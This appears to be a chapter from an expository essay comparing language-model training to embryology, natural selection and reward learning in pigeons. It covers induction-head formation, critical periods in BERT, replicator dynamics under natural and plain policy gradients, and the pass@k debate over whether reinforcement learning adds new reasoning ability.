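### Drawing the model as an embryo

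*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares research on finished models to anatomy and research on training to embryology. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison using the same 3-million-weight model. For each token in its context, they calculated 16 numbers, one per attention head, indicating whether that head helps or hinders prediction of the token. They then used UMAP, which places similar lists of numbers close together, to plot the tokens as points on a map. Embryologists map cells in the same way, using the activity of each cell's genes.

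Early in training the map was long and thin. It thickened between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction circuit formed, as tokens that continue a repeated sequence separated from the rest. The map also had an unexpected "spacing fin" of spaces that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many came before. The model apparently counts spaces, though nobody has found the mechanism. Wang and colleagues add that the fin's prominence probably depends on how their system splits text into tokens.

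Models trained from four seeds produced maps of much the same shape, although different heads performed induction. Embryos of one species likewise reach the same body plan despite small differences between individuals. But the "cells" on this map are pieces of text. The network's responses to them change during training, while the pieces don't grow or divide, so the map is better evidence of stages than of growth like an embryo's.

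### Suppressing a structure early in training

Experiments that block a structure can show whether later abilities depend on it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment on BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. As BERT trains, some heads come to link grammatically connected words, such as a noun and the adjective that describes it. These heads appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and the model's grammar began to improve sharply soon after.

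The researchers changed the loss to penalise or reward this attention pattern. The table gives results after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model picks the acceptable sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
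| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The lower grammar score under a permanent penalty suggests that the pattern helps the model with grammar, though a model without it still did much better than chance. The penalty may also have hurt the model in other ways, since grammatically connected words are useful for more than grammar. A brief penalty gave a slightly lower loss than no penalty, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

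When a penalty suppressed the pattern, the model began to improve by another strategy at around 6,000 steps. If the penalty lasted well beyond that point, the abrupt rise in syntactic attention never came. Lifting the penalty during the change of strategy gave the worst models. This looks like a critical period, such as the one in which a heat shock alters a fly's wing. A critical period is also compatible with selection. In kittens with one eye covered, the open eye's connections take over through competition, and Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention also competes with the other strategy.

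### A strategy that helps its rival

Competing strategies can also help each other form. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) again used handwritten characters, but each kind of character kept the same label throughout training. The network could copy the label beside a matching character in its context or remember the label for that kind of character. When the researchers swapped the labels in the context, the network gave the swapped label early in training, which showed that it was copying. Later in training it gave the remembered label, but it could do so only if that label appeared somewhere in the context, so the later strategy was a hybrid of the two.

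The two strategies share the second layer, where heads attend to a label and copy it to the output. They compete over the first layer, where heads attend to the previous token under the copying strategy and to their own position under the hybrid. A version of Singh and colleagues' model with single numbers in place of long lists has the loss

L = [(1 − abc)² + 0.1](1 − dbc)² + 0.1a²d²

Here b and c are the shared parts, a is the first-layer part that copying needs, and d is the one the hybrid needs. If the shared parts equal 1, copying alone (a = 1, d = 0) gives a loss of 0.1 and the hybrid alone (a = 0, d = 1) gives zero, so the network ends up using the hybrid. In the full model d is a longer list than a and takes longer to learn, so copying appears first and then fades.

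Without the 0.1 inside the square brackets, both strategies could reach zero loss, and the one learned faster would persist. Singh and colleagues produced this outcome in real networks. They made copying easier by making the matching character in the context an exact copy of the query character, and the copying strategy persisted.

The hybrid also helped copying to emerge. When only copying could solve the task, a network made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly if the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had already learned the hybrid. Second layers from a run in which only remembered labels worked also helped, but only if they were taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Earlier layers hadn't formed enough, and later ones were probably too specialised.

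This is partly selection at the level of strategies, because two strategies coexisted and the one with the lower loss displaced the other. It is development at the level of heads, because the same first-layer heads changed what they attended to. The strategy that prevailed also helped the other one form, which has no counterpart in the example of sorting children at a door.

### Circuits whose members change

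In larger models, even the set of heads that carries out induction can change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked three language models that each use about a billion weights at a time. Induction appeared early in all of them, but only about a third of the heads in either the first or the final circuit were in both. In one model, the two heads that were strongest early on attended to the right token more than 150 times as strongly as to others. By the end, their ratios had fallen to 3 and 1, while another head's had risen from 25 to 165. In a second model, heads joined the circuit but none left.

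This turnover resembles that of a population, but Xu doesn't show that new heads displaced old ones. Some of the early heads came to attend mostly to the first token of the text, whatever it was, and removing them no longer affected induction. Others came to find earlier occurrences of the current token, a step in the same computation, and removing them still impaired induction. Whether the circuit stayed the same depends on whether we identify it by its function or by its heads.

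Heads can have descendants if engineers deepen a model during training by copying its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the strongest induction heads in such models came from copies of early ones that then trained further. Deepening a model this way provides the copying that synapses lack. But copying whole layers duplicates useless heads along with useful ones, so the copying itself doesn't favour good heads.

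Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features instead of heads, through 32 saved copies of two models. Some features existed in the random starting network and gradually faded. Most began to form around step 1,000, when the directions representing features also turned sharply. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in timing (correlation 0.31). These results don't fit well with the idea that training mainly selects from features already present in the random starting network.

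In the first row of the table, the unit is a part of the circuit. In the second row it is a strategy, and in the others it is an attention head.

| Case | Variants together? | Kept for effects? | Unit changed? | Later variation shaped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts of an induction circuit | No rivals needed | Nothing kept over a rival | Yes | Growth of each speeds the others |
| Copying and hybrid strategies | Yes | Yes, by loss | Yes, through the first layer | Yes, through shared parts |
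| Induction heads in billion-weight models | Yes | Not shown | Yes, some change jobs | Not measured |
| Heads copied when a model grows | Yes | Not by the copying | Yes, by further training | Yes, copies start from early heads |

### Saphra's case for studying a model's history

Naomi Saphra, who worked on the BERT experiments, had argued for this kind of research in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. She criticises researchers who examine only a finished model and invent a purpose for whatever they find. A structure may instead be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training. It may also have depended on an earlier structure or competed with another. She advises repeating any analysis on several copies of the model saved during training, and adds that causal claims still require interventions.

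Saphra compares training to evolution, although she says that gradient descent is not literally evolution. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapted a famous line about biology: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." But much of her evidence is about the order in which things form within a single training run, and how later ones depend on earlier ones. A neuron that matters early in training but not later is more like the tail of a human embryo, which grows and disappears in one individual, than like the tailbone, which became vestigial over many generations.

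She also recommends comparing runs from different seeds. If a structure and an ability vary together across many runs, they are more likely to be connected. In the BERT study the two did not vary together, so the suppression experiments were needed. Such comparisons use a group of networks as evidence, but the networks don't compete or leave descendants.

Ordered stages, early parts that enable later ones, critical periods and similar outcomes across seeds are typical of development, but none of them rules out selection. In the two-gene population, the spread of A made the combination AB more likely, and a fitter gene variant usually takes over from many different starting frequencies. These histories are developmental because one network persists while its own parts change. The four signs help describe how that network developed.

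### Order without an inherited programme

An embryo develops in stages set by an evolved programme. Its eyes begin to form long before they are useful because its ancestors needed eyes. A network has no ancestors in this sense. The order in which its parts form comes from the data, the architecture and the loss, as experiments on each confirm. For example, changing the architecture allowed one-layer models to learn in context, and changing the loss kept BERT's syntactic heads from forming.

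In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training examples contributed most to forming induction heads in models with 14 to 160 million weights. Many of these examples were highly repetitive, such as computer markup. When they retrained the models without these examples, which made up at most a tenth of the data, induction heads formed later or were weaker at first. Repeating the examples made the heads form sooner, while removing or repeating random examples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strengths in every case, so the examples affected how quickly the heads formed more than how strong they became.

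Training runs with different seeds share their data, architecture and loss, which may be enough to produce the same stages without anything like a genome.

Because gradient descent follows no programme, a later stage also cannot explain why an earlier one occurred. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, previous-token heads form before the induction heads that need them, but this later need could not have caused gradient descent to build them. They may have started to form because they already helped the model predict common sequences.

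## Reward learning in animals and language models

A hungry pigeon wanders around a box, turning, preening and pecking at the walls. When it happens to peck a small disc called a key, a tray delivers grain, and soon it pecks the key far more often. Psychologists call this operant behaviour because it acts on the surroundings. A reinforcer is a consequence, such as grain, that makes the behaviour more likely. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* describes experiments in which a pen moved a small step across a paper tape with every response, so faster pecking drew a steeper line.

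The psychologist B. F. Skinner considered reinforcement a form of selection. *Selection by Consequences* (Skinner, 1981) distinguishes three levels at which variants arise and their consequences determine which of them last: the natural selection of species, the reinforcement of an individual's behaviour, and the evolution of cultures. A pigeon rewarded with grain pecks because of what followed its earlier pecks, not because of the grain to come. Skinner thought this kind of causation occurs only in living things and the machines they make, which could include a language model trained on reward.

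Reinforcement can also be cumulative. A pigeon almost never turns a full circle on its own, but a trainer can reward quarter turns until they are common, then only half turns, and so on. Each round of rewards makes the next movement more likely, like the balls that stay in place in Neander's rigged lottery. Skinner compared this training to the way natural selection builds a complex organ through a series of simpler forms.

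### Pecks as a population

A peck is over in a moment and has no offspring, unlike the organisms natural selection acts on, which exist at the same time and reproduce. Skinner acknowledged this difference, writing that reinforced behaviour is "transmitted" only in the sense that it remains in the individual's repertoire.

Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, tried to define selection so that it covered genes, antibodies and operant behaviour. Their definition requires repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction determines what gets copied more. Genes and B cells fit this well. Operant behaviour fits less well, because it is unclear what gets copied when a pigeon pecks again. The difficulty is smaller if lasting longer than rivals is enough for selection, as Garson holds for synapses.

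*Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* argues that selection can explain behaviour only if we treat an individual's behaviour as a population whose make-up changes. If 2 of a pigeon's first 100 movements are key pecks, and 60 of a later 100 are, the make-up of the population has changed, though no single peck has. But the members of this population occur one after another, and we could describe any change in how often something happens this way. When a river starts to flood more often, the make-up of its population of days changes without any selection among them.

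Pecking increases because the reward follows some movements and not others. Critics also complained that Hull and colleagues leave out stimuli. If grain comes only when the key is lit, the pigeon learns to peck when the light is on and to do other things when it is off. Counting movements doesn't capture this, because the change is in the connection between the light and the peck.

In Skinner's account, consequences select behaviour by changing the individual. He wrote that people act as they do "because they have been changed by those contingencies," meaning the arrangements that made certain rewards follow certain actions. He rejected the idea that people store records of past rewards and look them up.

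### Why this pigeon is wired to peck

Fred Dretske, whose clock collector illustrated the Negative View, thought that learning could explain what natural selection cannot. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguished the triggering cause of an event, which sets it off, from the structuring cause, which arranged things so that the trigger would have that effect. Pressing a button makes a doorbell ring, but the electrician's work explains why pressing it rings a bell instead of turning on a lamp.

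When the key lights up, the light triggers a peck, but the structuring cause is the pigeon's history of rewards. A state of its brain already indicated that the key was lit, and training connected this state to pecking because pecks at a lit key had brought grain. On Dretske's view, what the state indicates therefore helps explain why this pigeon pecks. On the Negative View, natural selection can't give such an explanation.

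Sober's test supports the contrast, since the same pigeon would have turned if the experimenter had rewarded turning instead of pecking.

The contrast also affects an objection to Neander. In *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology*, Buller argues that when selection spreads one useful gene, a useful combination of genes becomes more likely to arise somewhere in the population, but no particular organism becomes more likely to have it. Reward learning involves only one individual, and reinforcement makes that individual more likely to act in the rewarded way. Dretske's claim holds whether or not we call this process selection.

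### Rewarding a fixed list of answers

A language model trained on reward also learns from the consequences of what it tries. It samples several answers to a question, a program scores them, and gradient descent changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For mathematics and code, the program can often check whether an answer is correct.

The resemblance to natural selection is exact in one simplified case. Suppose the model has a fixed list of answers, each with its own adjustable number, θᵢ, called a logit. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

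pᵢ = e^θᵢ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂ + … + e^θₙ)

Let rᵢ be the reward for answer i, and let r̄ = p₁r₁ + … + pₙrₙ be the average reward. If each logit changes at a rate xᵢ, the probabilities change at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)

where x̄ is the average of the rates, weighted by the probabilities. An answer gains only if its logit rises faster than average.

If θᵢ alone rises at a rate of 1, then x̄ = pᵢ, so pᵢ grows at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and every other pⱼ shrinks at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Together, these shifts change the average reward at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). This rate is the gradient with respect to θᵢ, so the plain gradient method sets xᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

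The plain gradient raises the average reward as fast as possible for a given change in the logits. The natural gradient does so for a given change in the probabilities. To compute it, one divides the plain gradient by a matrix that has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on its diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. Multiplying the numbers rᵢ − r̄ by this matrix gives pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), which is the plain gradient, so the division gives xᵢ = rᵢ − r̄. (Adding the same constant to every xᵢ would not affect the probabilities.) The average of these rates is zero, which leaves

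dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, where pᵢ is the share of the population that is type i and rᵢ is that type's fitness. With only two types, it becomes the equation that described both the spread of a gene and Saxe's modes.

The plain gradient gives a different result:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ[pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − Σⱼ pⱼ²(rⱼ − r̄)]

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) traces the difference to the extra factor of pᵢ inside the brackets, which makes rare answers slow to spread.

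### How a rare answer spreads

Suppose a question has one right answer, which earns a reward of 1, and one wrong answer, which earns 0, and the right answer starts with a probability of 0.01. With a step size of 1, each natural gradient step raises the right answer's logit by 1 relative to the wrong answer's, which multiplies its odds by e, about 2.72. The odds start at 1 to 99 and after five steps are e⁵/99, or about 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.60.

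| Step | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0102 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.0104 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.0106 |
| 4 | 0.355 | 0.0108 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.0111 |

The plain gradient needs more than 50 steps to reach 0.60. An answer with probability zero would stay at zero under either method, because both equations multiply by pᵢ. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but it can assign one so low that the answer never appears in a sample.

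The factor of pᵢ comes from sampling. A program can reward an answer only when the model gives it, so an answer with a probability of 0.01 gets its reward about once in a hundred samples. To follow the replicator equation, the program would have to make that rare update a hundred times as large. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this kind of correction makes the updates noisier.

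Small groups of samples make the problem worse. If a program samples eight answers at a time, 92% of the groups won't contain the right answer. GRPO, which rates each answer against the others in its group, learns nothing from a group in which every answer scores zero.

Slow recovery is a disadvantage when circumstances change. Hennes and colleagues used a game in which a player tries to match an opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By then, the plain gradient has made tails so unlikely that its probability recovers slowly. A method that multiplies each choice's odds, as in the natural gradient column, adapts much faster.

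The two equations also treat equally good answers differently. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 20% and 10%, and a wrong answer has 70%. Under the replicator equation, the right answers keep their ratio of 2 to 1 and end at about 67% and 33%. Under the plain gradient, they are at about 92.5% and 6.5% by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proved that the more common of two equally good options always pulls further ahead under the plain gradient.

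A biologist would expect the relative frequency of two equally fit variants to change only by chance. Here the rarer one steadily declines relative to the other because it started out rarer, so its decline isn't evidence that it was worse. Reward explains why the right answers displaced the wrong one, but which right answer came to dominate depended on their starting probabilities.

### Answers that share weights

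A real language model produces all its answers with the same weights, rather than having a separate logit for each one, so changing the probability of one answer usually changes the probabilities of others.

For example, suppose answers A, B and C have logits s + a, s + b and c. The shared weight s might make the model write out its working, which A and B both include. If the model gives answer A and an update raises both s and a by 1, A's logit rises by 2 and B's by 1, although the model never tried B and B may be wrong. This multiplies the odds of B against C by e. Under the replicator equation, those odds could change only if B and C earned different rewards.

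A gene can spread because it sits beside a favoured one, but only if organisms that breed carry it. B, however, becomes more likely without appearing in any sample, and it may even be an answer to a different question. The neural tangent kernel measures side effects of this kind.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a model to make such an effect easy to see. They put a label, A or B, in front of each of 375 multiple-choice science questions and trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, to respond in two ways. As "Alice," it answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. As "Bob," it did the reverse. After training, the model used each name about half the time.

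They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, regardless of the name the model answered under. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the two sets contained the same questions. Rewarding answers to B questions had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion weights.

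If we treat Alice and Bob as the variants, this is selection, because both were present together, one earned more reward, and the other disappeared. The model's final accuracy on A questions was close to the original Gemma model's 65%, so it probably learned little new about science from the reward. The model was also never rewarded for refusing B questions, a behaviour that spread because Alice had it.

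The example is clear because Barzdukas and colleagues put the variants in the model. Ordinary models may not contain such distinct sets of behaviour, and even in this one, the disappearance of Bob's answers doesn't show what happened to the weights behind them. One could test this by starting the trained model's reply with "I am Bob" and checking whether it still answers B questions. If it does, training mostly changed which of the two the model answers as; otherwise, training also damaged the model's ability to answer as Bob.

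### Old abilities or new ones

Barzdukas and colleagues' model could answer the questions before they rewarded it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the same is true of models that seem to learn to reason when trained on reward. They compared each model with its base model, the version before this training.

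They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and reward training changes these figures to 90% and zero:

| | pass@1 | pass@128 |
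|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 96% |
| After reward training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts on the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

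Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one sound chain of reasoning. They also found that the trained model's answers were ones its base model was already likely to give, though they checked this on only two competition problems. They concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, without adding new ones.

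Pass@k falls partly because the trained model's answers become less varied, and a model that gives nearly the same answer every time gains little from more attempts. The plain gradient gives more weight to answers that are already common, which would reduce variety. But when Yue and colleagues made the trained model's answers as varied as the base model's, it still fell behind the base model.

Distillation, in which a model trains on answers written by a stronger one, had a different effect. The distilled model beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. It learned from solutions it might never have produced itself, whereas reward training can only score what the model already produces.

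These results fit the selectional reading, but they come from models with at most 32 billion weights and training runs of limited length. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could make a model surpass its base model. When they increased the number of answers sampled per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher in the end.

The equations suggest why the length of training might matter. In the earlier example, an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches one half after about 14 steps of the natural gradient, but after about half a million steps of the plain gradient. A short run could therefore make it look as if reward only strengthens common answers. Longer training won't make a rare answer common if the model has already found another way to get the reward, because rᵢ − r̄ is zero once every answer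 it gives is right.

Rewards can also help a model solve problems that the base model rarely solves, by improving skills that it can then combine in new ways. Suppose a problem requires two steps, and the base model gets each right 1% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is only about 2.5%. Now suppose that rewards on easier, one-step problems raise the chance of getting each step right to 90%. If both skills carry over, the model will solve the harder problem 81% of the time, although it was never rewarded for an answer that contained both steps.

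Both steps were present before this training, but their combination was effectively absent. Whether the training created an ability therefore depends on what we count as an ability. The same issue arose with the combination AB in the two-gene population.

*Curriculum* training uses this by giving a model tasks in a planned order, much as a trainer rewards quarter turns before half turns. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The two positions are compatible if Yue and colleagues' result applies when rewards reach only solutions the model already samples, and a curriculum changes which solutions it samples.

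### Selected behaviour and altered mechanisms

Pass@k can't show how a mechanism arose, because it counts correct answers and doesn't measure the circuits that produced them. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts before training and nine times in ten afterwards. The model could already produce the solution before training, but its weights must have changed for it to do so reliably. Training may have strengthened a rarely active circuit, or it may have built a new one that produces the same solution. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, GRPO made only small changes to the weights, which suggests strengthening but doesn't show that any particular circuit was strengthened.

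Natural selection and reward training also act on behaviour in different ways. Buller points out that natural selection can favour a behaviour only indirectly, by acting on animals whose genes build the mechanism for it. Gazelles, for example, leap into the air when they spot a predator, and a gazelle that never meets one still inherits the mechanism for leaping. In reward training, the program scores an answer that the model has actually given and changes the weights that produced it, without any model inheriting a mechanism from a more successful one.

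The unit is a kind of movement in the table's first row, an answer in the second, a set of behaviours in the third and a circuit in the last.

| Case | Variants together? | Kept for effects? | Unit changed? | Later variation shaped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pigeon's movements | One after another | Yes | No | Yes, when a trainer shapes them |
| Fixed answers with separate logits | Yes | Yes, though a head start decides between equals | Only in share | No new answers arise |
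| Alice and Bob | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Yes, Alice's habits spread to other questions |
| Circuits behind a model's answers | Not always | Only through the answers they help produce | Yes | Yes, through shared weights |

A model's answers can undergo selection while the circuits that produce them develop. If a model gives a certain answer because similar answers earned rewards earlier and others did not, selection among answers explains well what the model does. But it does not explain well how the model does it, because different circuits can earn the same reward. For example, some networks learned modular addition by the clock method and others by the pizza method. Both kinds could give the right sums, so a program that scored only the sums could not have distinguished them. To explain why a model has one circuit rather than the other, researchers would need to follow its weights through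 training.
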